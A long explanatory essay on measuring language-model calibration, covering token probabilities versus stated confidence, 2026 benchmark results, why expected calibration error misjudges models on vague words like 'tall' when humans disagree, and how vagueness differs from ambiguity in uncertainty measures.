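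A calibration test compares confidence with the rate of being right, but a token probability may not be an estimate of that rate. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, distinguish three things that the probability of a piece of text might track. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, and people write about heads more often than tails:

| What the probability tracks | Example of a prompt | Ideal result |
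|---|---|---|
| How often text continues this way (completion distribution) | "The coin landed on" | "Heads" has a probability above 0.6, because it is the more common thing to write |
| Which response is best (response distribution) | "Predict the next toss" | "Heads" has a probability of 1, because always predicting heads is right most often |
| How likely the event is (event distribution) | "What is the chance of heads?" | The model writes "60%" |

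How often people write something can be a poor guide to what the world is like. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

How often a model should give an answer can also differ from the chance that the answer is right. Wagner and Abend discuss the question "When was Mark Bils born?" If a model's best guess is 22 March 1958, it should give that date every time, even if the date is unlikely to be right. The probability of the text is then close to 1, and a calibration test will report overconfidence. Wagner and Abend call this interpretation a "category error" because the two probabilities should not be expected to match. They recommend asking the model to state probabilities in its answer.

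Results from Nakkiran and colleagues support much of this argument. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions, other factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models trained further to follow instructions were not well calibrated, and these were typically overconfident. In one comparison of three related models, calibration remained good after training on example responses but not after further training on people's preferences between responses.

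Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the calibration of base models to how these models learn. Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its samples agree. It could predict its training text better by making the most common answer less likely on those questions. Training should find this easy improvement if the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. A model usually cannot do so when it works through a long calculation before answering, and calibration on mathematics problems does break down in that case. But base models then become underconfident, because the most common answer is almost always right even though many individual samples are wrong. Wagner and Abend's argument predicts overconfidence, so it does not cover this case.

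Training for good responses does not always destroy the information in token probabilities either. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with human feedback and found that its probabilities were too extreme. Spreading them out by the same fixed amount largely restored calibration on three different tests. This adjustment could not have worked if the model had put all its probability on its best guess. Wagner and Abend are right that an uncorrected token probability need not be a credence, but researchers can sometimes recover a useful measure of confidence from it.

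Dixon's results support the same conclusion. In his medical example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Rewording the prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing here, and their total is still 0.60. Even this total is not the probability that the case is urgent, and a correction learned from other cases might lower it to 0.51. In Dixon's tests on two models, grouping phrases and correcting their totals in this way gave more accurate probabilities than the percentages that the models wrote. Asking for a percentage is therefore not always the best option, which is consistent with Wagner and Abend, who make an exception for methods with a separately trained estimator.

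### Measurements from 2026

Most recent tests of leading models have them state their confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each asked three times. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model chose one of four options and gave a probability that its choice was correct.

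Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Because this is above 0.25, the model must have been miscalibrated.

Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but a calibrated model that is right half the time can score between 0.1875 and 0.25, even though it is more accurate than random guessing. When models differ in accuracy, ranking them by Brier score therefore shows less about their calibration than it appears to.

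Two other tests report calibration errors directly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes a task in which models fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 each had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13 with an accuracy of only 41%. Gemini 3 had the second-best performance but an ECE of 0.27. Averages can hide large errors. For example, GPT-5.2 was off by 0.008 at the highest level of confidence but by 0.5 in its worst bin.

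*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports on models that answer questions by acting as agents. GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its average confidence in them was 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct. Nearly all its answers fell in that range, so a user had little basis for deciding which ones to check.

The largest gap comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because the problem was already solved or the statement was faulty. The model then tried to prove or disprove the other 87. A result counted as correct if the proof checker Lean accepted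 it and the formal statement matched the conjecture.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The table gives the gaps needed for the ECE:

ECE = (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.513

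The model forecast that it would settle about 54 of the conjectures, and it settled 9. That is a remarkable mathematical result but a very poor forecast. A calibrated forecaster who picks only problems with at least a 50% chance of success should still succeed on at least half of them, so the model's choice of problems does not excuse the forecast. But the outcome also depends on how much effort the model put in, which Khaitan and colleagues did not fix in advance.

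The probabilities were still useful for choosing what to work on. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. If it had stated 10.3% for every problem, its ECE would have been 0 and its Brier score would have improved from 0.351 to 0.093, but a mathematician could not have used those probabilities to decide where to start.

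Developers seldom publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They argue that developers could add these results immediately for most existing benchmarks, which already score answers as right or wrong. For open-ended writing, where many responses may be acceptable, researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as correct.

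## Why a calibration score does not show how a model applies a vague word

"Is a man of 182 cm tall?" is a yes-or-no question, but a calibration test still needs an answer to mark the model against. How a model handles "tall" appears in its application curve, which gives, for each height, how readily the model applies the word. A population of speakers has a curve too, namely the share of them who call a man of each height tall. The argument that a calibration score does not reveal a model's curve has four premises:

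1. Calibration needs a right answer for each item.
2. Borderline items have no right answer that anyone can consult, either because there is none or because nobody can know it.
3. If the majority verdict serves as the right answer, the score penalises a model that reproduces the gradation in people's verdicts.
4. A model can be calibrated to the majority verdict and still have the wrong application curve.

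A curve is "wrong" here if it differs from the curve of the speakers whose word it is. Premises 1 and 2 explain why researchers need a substitute for the right answer, and premises 3 and 4 are about the substitute they usually choose.

### What researchers compare the confidence with

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) points out that the standard definition of calibration assumes every prediction is either right or wrong. But the formula for expected calibration error (ECE) strictly requires only a yes-or-no outcome for each item, and that outcome does not have to be the truth.

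Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, show how much a calibration score depends on the choice of outcome. They had seven language models, including GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets as offensive or not and state a confidence for each label. The ECE was 0.160 when they compared the models' labels with the majority of human labellers, and 0.218 when they compared them with one individual labeller. When they compared a model's labels with its own labels from another run, the ECEs for offensive language and hate speech were between 0.074 and 0.096. They conclude that a confidence score "has no target-independent interpretation".

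So premise 1 needs a small correction. Calibration needs an outcome for each item, and the score measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy only if the outcome is based on the correct answer. Agreement between two runs of the same model is also an outcome, but both runs can give the same wrong answer.

More careful instructions to the labellers would not produce a correct answer for the man of 182 cm. The labellers already know what "tall" means, and the doubt is whether it applies to him. Researchers could fix a threshold of 180 cm, as the basketball coach did, but the test would then measure whether the model follows their rule, not how it applies the ordinary word. Most researchers instead collect several verdicts and take the majority.

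### Five heights and three models

Suppose we ask a large group of speakers whether each of five men is tall, and the second column below shows the share who say "tall". These are the shares we would get if speakers' thresholds were spread evenly from 176 cm to 186 cm. The last three columns show three invented models' confidence in the answer "tall". The copying model's confidence matches the speakers' shares, the step model's jumps from 0 to 1 between the second and third heights, and the constant model's is always 0.6.

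| Height | Speakers who say "tall" | Majority verdict | Copying model | Step model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176.5 cm | 5% | Not tall | 0.05 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 179 cm | 30% | Not tall | 0.30 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 182 cm | 60% | Tall | 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 184.5 cm | 85% | Tall | 0.85 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 186 cm | 100% | Tall | 1.00 | 1 | 0.6 |

The copying model gives whichever answer it favours, so it calls the shortest man "not tall" with a confidence of 0.95. It agrees with the majority about all five men, but its average confidence is (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 + 1.00) / 5 = 0.82, so its ECE is 0.18. The step model also agrees with the majority every time, and it is always certain, so its ECE is 0. The constant model agrees with the majority about three of the five men and is always 60% confident, so its ECE is also 0.

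The two models with perfect scores have the wrong curves. The step model treats the 182 cm man the same as the 186 cm man, although 40% of speakers would not call the 182 cm man tall. The constant model's output does not change with height.

We can instead score the models against individual speakers. We count each speaker's verdict as 1 for "tall" and 0 for "not tall", then average the squared difference between the verdict and the model's confidence in "tall". A lower score is better. For the copying model and the man of 182 cm, the score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Over all five heights, the copying model now comes first with 0.125, followed by the step model with 0.18 and the constant model with 0.248. The copying model cannot reach 0 because the speakers disagree, but no other set of five confidences would score lower.

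The majority verdict is also less stable than the table suggests. If we asked only five speakers about the 182 cm man, there would be a 32% chance that most of them said "not tall". The step model would then be wrong about him, and if the other verdicts stayed the same, its ECE would be 0.2 instead of 0, even though neither the model nor the language had changed.

### A perfect copy of people's judgements

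Baan and colleagues found the same effect in real judgements. They used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence was definitely correct given the first, definitely incorrect, or neither. One pair describes an elderly woman first as crafting a design on a loom and then as sewing. For this pair, 35 people chose "definitely correct", 34 "definitely incorrect" and 31 "neither".

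They then considered an "oracle", a classifier that looks up the 100 judgements and assigns each option a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. The majority's option always gets the highest probability, so the oracle's accuracy is 1, but its ECE is 0.25. When accuracy is 1, the ECE is 1 minus the average confidence, so the most popular option must have received 75% of the votes on average.

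For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on the same task. It agreed with the majority on 74% of the pairs, and its ECE was 0.14. By this measure, RoBERTa was better calibrated than the oracle, which copies people's judgements perfectly, even though RoBERTa got the majority verdict wrong on about a quarter of the pairs. A version of ECE that checks each option separately gave the same order, with an error of 10% for RoBERTa and 16% for the oracle.

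People can disagree about these pairs for reasons other than vagueness. Some judges may have thought that weaving counts as sewing, and others may have pictured a different scene. The arithmetic is the same whatever made the judges disagree.

A defender of ECE can reply that the oracle's numbers are answers to the wrong question. Anyone who knows that 60% of speakers call a 182 cm man "tall" should answer "tall" with a confidence of 1 when asked what the majority thinks. On that question, the step model is right and the copying model is underconfident. The reply is correct, and it shows what premise 3 means. ECE's arithmetic is sound, but one number cannot be both a forecast of the majority verdict and a measure of how far speakers apply the word, so a test that scores the forecast does not measure the application.

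### Measures for single items

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model's probabilities with people's judgements one item at a time:

- **Distribution error (DistCE)** is half the sum of the differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares, ignoring signs. With only two options, it is the difference between the model's confidence in "tall" and the share of speakers who say "tall".
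- **Entropy error (EntCE)** is the difference between how widely the model spreads its probability and how widely people's judgements spread.
- **Ranking score (RankCS)** is the share of items on which the model puts the options in the same order of popularity as people do.

The oracle has no error on any of them. The average distribution error across the five heights is 0 for the copying model, 0.18 for the step model and 0.30 for the constant model.

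The entropy error is a poor guide on its own because it compares only how spread out the probabilities are. As Baan and colleagues note, it does not depend on how the options rank. A model with a confidence of 0.7 in "tall" for the man of 179 cm would have an entropy error of 0, although only 30% of speakers call him tall.

These measures show that lowering a model's ECE may do little to improve how closely it matches people's judgements. Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, which divides the scores behind its probabilities by one fixed number. They chose the number using the test pairs themselves, which gave the lowest ECE the method could reach on those pairs. The ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. RoBERTa made fewer very large errors, but it also matched people almost exactly on fewer pairs. Its ranking score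 stayed at 0.62 because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

To see what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues twice drew 20 of the 100 human judgements for each pair and treated the shares among those 20 as a model's predictions. The two sets of errors had almost the same distribution, differing by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distribution of RoBERTa's errors differed from that of the first set by 0.500 before the correction and 0.454 after it. The comparison slightly favours the human samples, because the 20 judgements were among the 100 used to score them, but this cannot explain so large a gap.

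### How far later studies repeat the result

The oracle's ECE depends only on how the 100 judges voted, so newer models cannot change it. Later studies can show whether models that fit the majority vote also match how the judges' votes were split.

The closest follow-up, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), again uses older kinds of model. It compares two ECEs, one against the majority label and one against labels drawn at random from individual annotators. In an artificial example where one group of items had labels split 70 to 30, temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels lowered the first ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the second from 6.26% to 9.64%. The correction therefore improved the usual score but worsened the match with annotators.

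The results on ChaosNLI were less dramatic. Fitting to majority labels reduced the second ECE from 27.8% to 10.6% for RoBERTa-Large, a bigger version of the model that Baan and colleagues tested. Fitting to the annotators' shares reduced it to 3.2%. The model was so overconfident before fitting that even majority labels, the wrong target, moved it in the right direction, though not far enough.

The choice of target mattered even less in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of judging the severity of cyberbullying. Correcting a model towards majority labels cut its distance from the annotators' shares from 0.318 to 0.237, and correcting it towards the shares themselves cut it to 0.233. On another measure, the figure fell from 0.294 to 0.164 with majority labels and to 0.144 with the shares. Calibrating to the majority can be useful for a very overconfident model, but Premise 3 still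 holds because the same correction would make a model that already matched the annotators worse.

Studies of large language models support parts of the argument. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to detect sarcasm. After training on majority labels alone, its accuracy was 85.1%, and its confidence differed from the annotators' shares by 0.313 on average. When they also trained it to give reasons and a confidence, its accuracy was 83.3% and the average difference was 0.134. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore have very different curves. Lu and colleagues also found that training on majority labels alone tends to push confidence towards 0 and 1, which is how the step model behaves.

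*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ChaosNLI before and after they wrote out their reasoning. On one set of pairs, reasoning reduced a Qwen3 model's agreement with the majority from 68.8% to 64.4% but moved its probabilities closer to the share of judges who chose each label. This shows that a model can match the spread of people's judgements better while becoming less accurate. The paper did not measure ECE, so it does not show whether that match can also improve without better calibration.

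Other results suggest that current models do not track disagreement among people well. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40 answers from each of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for each of 2,000 Reddit comments. The spread of a model's answers correlated with the spread of people's labels at only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same kind of comments. Each comment had only three to five human labels, so the human spread was a rough estimate, which would have lowered all of these correlations.

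In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models voted on ChaosNLI pairs. The average distance between the panel's votes and people's judgements was 0.192 for the third of the pairs on which people agreed most and 0.345 for the third on which they agreed least. Some of this increase would occur with any nine voters. If people all agreed, nine of them chosen at random would match the whole group exactly, but if people split evenly among three options, the nine would on average be 0.18 away. The panel did worse than nine random people would, but the increase overstates how much worse it did on the divisive pairs.

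### If "tall" has a hidden boundary

Epistemicists hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can find, so they will object that each of the five men is either tall or not tall. Premise 2 still holds if they are right, because a calibration test can only use answers that somebody can look up.

If the hidden boundary is at 183 cm, then the man of 182 cm is not tall, the majority is wrong about him, and the step model's true ECE is 0.2 instead of 0. Nobody could discover this and correct the score. Under epistemicism, calibration is meaningful for borderline cases, but nobody could test it there.

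Epistemicists hold that the way people use "tall" determines where its boundary lies, but in ways too complicated to trace. Their view gives no reason to expect the boundary at the height where half of speakers say "tall", rather than where a third or nine-tenths do, so it does not support treating the majority verdict as the best available guess.

### Whether the constant model proves anything about vagueness

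The constant model's perfect ECE does not depend on the word "tall", since the model that stated a confidence of 0.7 for all ten factual questions also had a perfect ECE. *When the Next Step Is Not One Step* (2026) reports a real case in which three models predicted the next event in a running computer program. All three were overconfident, and none had a lower ECE than a fixed prediction that ignored the program.

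The Brier score, which is the average squared error, does catch the constant model. We can calculate both it and the ECE against the majority and against individual speakers:

| Model | ECE against the majority | Squared error against the majority | ECE against individual speakers | Squared error against individual speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.18 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Step | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
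| Constant | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.248 |

Squared error against the majority clearly penalizes the constant model but still ranks the step model above the copying model. ECE against individual speakers clearly penalizes the step model but barely penalizes the constant one, and it would give a perfect score to a model that always output 0.56, the average share. Of the four scores, only the last ranks the copying model first and the constant model last. The case against calibration as a test of vague words therefore rests on the step model, which does well under both scores that use the majority.

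A model can also get an ECE of 0 against individual speakers without giving every man the same probability. Suppose its probabilities match the share of speakers who say "tall" at each of the three middle heights, but it gives 0.525 to both the shortest and the tallest man. The average share for those two men is 0.525, so the errors cancel out. Yet this model gives "tall" a lower probability for the 186 cm man than for the 182 cm man.

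The result also depends on squaring the errors. If we average the absolute differences between each model's confidence and each speaker's verdict instead, the step model scores 0.18 and the copying model 0.25, so the step model again has the lower error. The distribution error of Baan and colleagues avoids this by comparing the model's confidence with the share of speakers who give each verdict. But if researchers collected only one verdict per item, every share would be 0 or 1, and the distribution error would also favour the step model.

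Squared error works even with one verdict per item, if there are many items. Tao and colleagues found something similar with a logarithmic score, which is also lowest when a model reports the true shares. When they fitted RoBERTa-Large to a single label for each ChaosNLI pair, its expected calibration error against individual annotators was 2.8%, about the same as the 3.2% from fitting it to all 100 labels.

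### Errors about clear cases

A calibration test can still show that a model is confidently wrong at the ends of its curve, where a vague word clearly applies or clearly does not. If we change the step model so that it is certain the man of 186 cm is not tall, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.2. Every speaker calls that man tall, so we can safely treat the majority verdict as the right answer.

We could not tell from the score alone that this had happened. The altered step model has an ECE of 0.2 because it gets a clear case badly wrong, while the copying model's is 0.18 because it reflects how speakers divide over borderline cases.

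The items in a test determine how much its calibration score depends on the middle of the curve. Suppose we add 95 heights on which all speakers agree, and the copying and step models are both certain and correct about all of them. The copying model's ECE falls from 0.18 to 0.009 and the step model's stays at 0, so ECE barely distinguishes the two. ChaosNLI is at the other extreme, because it contains only sentence pairs on which at most three of five earlier judges had agreed. The oracle's ECE would be well below 0.25 on a more typical set of pairs.

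*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports good calibration scores for current models. Across 15 text-labelling tasks, the median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. On tasks where people nearly always agree, a model whose confidence in a label matched the share of people who chose it could score this well, and so could a model whose confidence jumped from low to high once that share passed half. Where people often disagree, the second model would score better. The low scores are good evidence that these models rarely make confident mistakes about the labels, but they do not show how the models treat borderline texts.

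### Matching the speakers' verdicts

Researchers can avoid relying on the majority verdict by comparing a model with the full distribution of people's answers. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where annotators disagree, their distribution is itself the correct target. For the population's application curve, this is true almost by definition. If, at every height, a model's confidence in "tall" equals the share of speakers who say "tall", the model has the same curve as the speakers.

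*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) defines this task formally. Each item has a probability *p* that a person from the relevant population would say yes, and the model has to estimate *p*. For the 182 cm man, *p* is 0.6. Premise 2 does not apply here, because a survey can measure the share of speakers who call him tall even if nothing can establish whether he is tall.

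The answer depends on which speakers we ask. Baan and colleagues warn that one set of votes may combine groups that use a word differently, so that the overall share describes none of them. If 90% of the teachers at a primary school and 30% of the members of a basketball club call the 182 cm man tall, an equal mixture of the two groups gives 60%. A model that outputs 0.6 matches the mixture but neither group.

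A test that scores a model on matching the speakers' shares also no longer measures how well the model assesses its own answers. A person can use "tall" much as other people do without having any view about how other people use it, or about how reliable their own judgements are. The copying model passes because of how readily it says "tall", without having to assess whether it is right. Baan and colleagues call a match of this kind calibration to human uncertainty, but the speakers need not be uncertain. Of those asked about the man of 182 cm, 60% might say "tall" and 40% "not tall", all without hesitation.

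The difference matters if a system acts on the result. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to estimate how a crowd would label a text, and lets the main model answer only if its probabilities are close to that estimate. It explicitly tests whether the model is close to the crowd instead of whether it is correct. One version also withholds answers when the main model is close to the crowd but spreads its probability widely. That version could withhold the copying model's answer about the man of 182 cm, even though the model has matched the speakers exactly. This makes sense if the aim is to answer only when people agree, but a withheld answer would not mean that the model lacked any knowledge about the man or the word.

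We can still test a model's calibration if we ask about the speakers instead of the man. For example, we could ask, "What share of English speakers would call a 182 cm man 'tall'?" The correct answer is 60%. That figure is the content of the answer, much like the stated probabilities that Wagner and Abend recommend, and not the model's confidence in the answer.

To test calibration, we would also need a confidence level for the model's estimate, such as a range that it gives an 80% chance of containing the true share. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of its ranges over many such questions should contain the shares that surveys find. A model could pass this test without applying "tall" as speakers do. It might correctly estimate that 60% of speakers would call the 182 cm man tall, and still call him tall itself every time.

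## Whether vagueness is ambiguity, disagreement or random noise

Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish a model's epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model could reduce, from its aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data or the question and would remain even for a perfect model. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should still give heads a probability of 0.5.

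Hesitation over whether a man of 180 cm is tall may seem aleatoric, like uncertainty about a coin toss, since neither a better tape measure nor a larger model would end it. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) uses "semantic uncertainty" for the range of meanings and continuations that a prompt allows, and describes it as closer to aleatoric than to epistemic uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to ambiguity, conflicting inputs or noise. It does not list vagueness separately, so vagueness would have to be a case of one of these to count as aleatoric.

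### What a clarifying question can settle

A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings. If someone says "meet me at the bank", they could mean the riverbank or the building with the cash machines, and we can find out which by asking them.

Asking for the comparison class does not settle whether the man of 180 cm is "tall", because he is still a borderline case of "tall for an adult man". Only a question such as "At least how many centimetres?" would end the hesitation, and most speakers would have to make up a number, as the basketball coach did. They would be deciding where to draw the line, whereas a speaker who explains "bank" reports what they already meant.

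Many words are both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that "harmful" remains vague after we settle on one of its meanings, such as emotional harm. We may still be unsure whether a tactless joke counts.

Supervaluationism can make vagueness look like ambiguity, with a separate meaning of "tall" for every admissible threshold. The comparison helps explain the logic of borderline statements, but asking speakers which threshold they meant would not be useful, because they have not chosen one.

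Ambiguity is an awkward example of aleatoric uncertainty. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study medical questions that leave out details about the patient, such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" They define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy, or spread, of the distribution of answers to a question, and describe it as irreducible even for a perfectly trained model. Yet their system reduces it by asking the user for the missing details. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that, for this reason, ambiguity does not fit well into the usual split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A listener who does not know which bank the speaker meant is missing a fact about the speaker, just like the listener who did not know what the ladder was for.

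### How uncertainty measures handle ambiguous questions

Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 uncertainty measures on GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, and human annotators checked them. Each set contained a clear question with one correct answer, a question with several correct answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and an ambiguous question that nobody could answer without more context.

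They scored each measure by discarding the answers with the highest uncertainty on that measure and checking how much the quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 means the measure ranked the answers as well as possible, and 0 means it did no better than discarding answers at random. The table shows the scores for four of the measures, averaged over the five models.

| Measure | Clear questions | Questions with several answers | Clear and ambiguous questions |
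|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with similarity of meaning | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence that the model states | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures did worse on both of the harder sets, but for opposite reasons. A model that can name both factions in the English Civil War may give each a probability of 0.5, so its uncertainty score is high even though either answer is correct. When a question was ambiguous, the models almost never requested clarification and usually answered one reading of it. If a model answers the same reading every time, its sampled answers agree and its uncertainty score is low. Gemma 3 12B's uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions it got wrong.

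Goloburda and colleagues counted an answer to an ambiguous question as correct only if the model asked for clarification. The models rarely did, so nearly all of these answers were counted as wrong, and a good measure should have flagged them. They left out reasoning models, which may ask for clarification more often.

These results are a problem for methods that detect ambiguity by looking for varied answers. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, propose looking at the readings of the question instead. Their method has a model list possible clarifications of the question, without having to answer it, and uses the semantic entropy of those clarifications to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

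They tested this on questions about facts and images, and on requests to databases. Their best version distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method based on answers. Neither score is far above chance, but the new method needed 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

A model may contain information about ambiguity that is not reflected in its confidence. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried six uncertainty measures on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. For Llama 3.1 8B, each measure detected ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55, while classifiers using the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. Knowing which questions were ambiguous also helped to predict errors, because high uncertainty was a much better sign of a wrong answer on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous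 ones.

Liu and colleagues also used internal activations. They had a language model rewrite clear medical questions to make them less specific, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart. Asking for clarification when the classifier detected ambiguity raised answer accuracy by 9.48% on average. But the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the style of the rewritten questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues make the same criticism of another study that compared original and reworded questions.

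### Whether any of the test questions are vague

None of these studies set out to test words that are vague but not ambiguous. Goloburda and colleagues made their ambiguous questions by removing a critical piece of information, so putting it back restores a single correct answer. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) explains that AmbigQA gives each reading of an ambiguous question its own rewording and answer. For example, the most common rock in the Earth's crust is granite if we mean the continents, and mafic rock if we mean the ocean floor.

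The word "vagueness" appears in two of the datasets, but with other meanings. Nahum and colleagues used database questions from *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), which divides them into three types, one of them called vagueness. In its example, a question about a "banking institution" could refer to a bank, a branch or both. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives another example, a question about a candidate's "required experience" when the database lists both minimum and preferred years. The user can say which they meant. Saparina and Lapata note that many people distinguish vagueness from ambiguity, but treat it as a type of ambiguity for simplicity.

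Liu and colleagues use "semantic vagueness" to mean replacing a specific description with a broader one. This is generality, as in the reply "he is in some bar", and the patient can supply the missing detail.

The closest thing to a vague item is "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", from a small set of yes-or-no questions that Staliūnaitė and colleagues used. Two historians who agreed about every event might still disagree about how much decline makes an age "dark". But the dataset includes the question because the evidence conflicts, with the collapse of Roman institutions on one side and Islamic and Carolingian achievements on the other. The dataset does not separate that conflict from doubt about what "dark" means.

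Methods for ambiguity may also give strange results for vague words. Suppose we apply the method of Nahum and colleagues to "Is a man of 180 cm tall?", and the model lists ten equally likely thresholds, from 177 cm to 186 cm in whole centimetres. The entropy of these readings is ln 10 = 2.30. If the model lists the thresholds to the millimetre instead, there are 100 readings and the entropy doubles to 4.61, although "tall" is no vaguer.

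The method would also give the same scores for a man of 200 cm, who is tall on every reading, because it uses only the readings. Nahum and colleagues accept this kind of result for ambiguity. In their example, the world's tallest building may be the same whether we measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but they argue that the difference could matter later in a conversation. For vague words, though, we need the answers to separate borderline cases from clear ones. The answer for the 200 cm man is always "tall", so the entropy of the answers is 0. For the 180 cm man, 40% of the thresholds give "tall", so the entropy is 0.67, whether we count in centimetres or millimetres.

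### Disagreement and the DELTA score

Researchers often measure disagreement between people and call it ambiguity. For example, *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) treats the entropy of annotators' labels as the true ambiguity of some of its texts. But people can disagree about a precise rule. If a fairground ride requires a height of at least 180 cm, staff who have only a photograph of a visitor may disagree about whether he is tall enough to ride. People can also agree about a vague word, as when every member of a basketball team says a man of 182 cm is not tall.

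Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a more careful measure called DELTA. They use "ambiguity" broadly, to include vagueness, and score a rule by how far people's judgements conflict when they apply it to particular cases. Each rater answers two questions about each case, whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the rater's judgement is:

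x = (permits + (1 − prohibits)) / 2

So x is 1 if the rule only permits the case, 0 if it only prohibits it, and 0.5 if the rater gives the same answer to both questions. If x̄ is the average judgement of all the raters, the score for the case is:

d = 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

The rule's DELTA score is the average of d over all cases. Dong and colleagues interpret x as the probability that the rater would give a favourable verdict. Two verdicts drawn at random from the panel then conflict with probability 2 × x̄ × (1 − x̄), and doubling this gives a scale from 0 to 1.

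They also show that the score splits exactly into two parts:

d = 4 × (average of x × (1 − x)) + 4 × (variance of x)

The first term measures indecision within raters and is 0 if every judgement is 0 or 1. The second measures how much raters differ and is 0 if they all give the same judgement. The variance is the average squared distance of the judgements from x̄.

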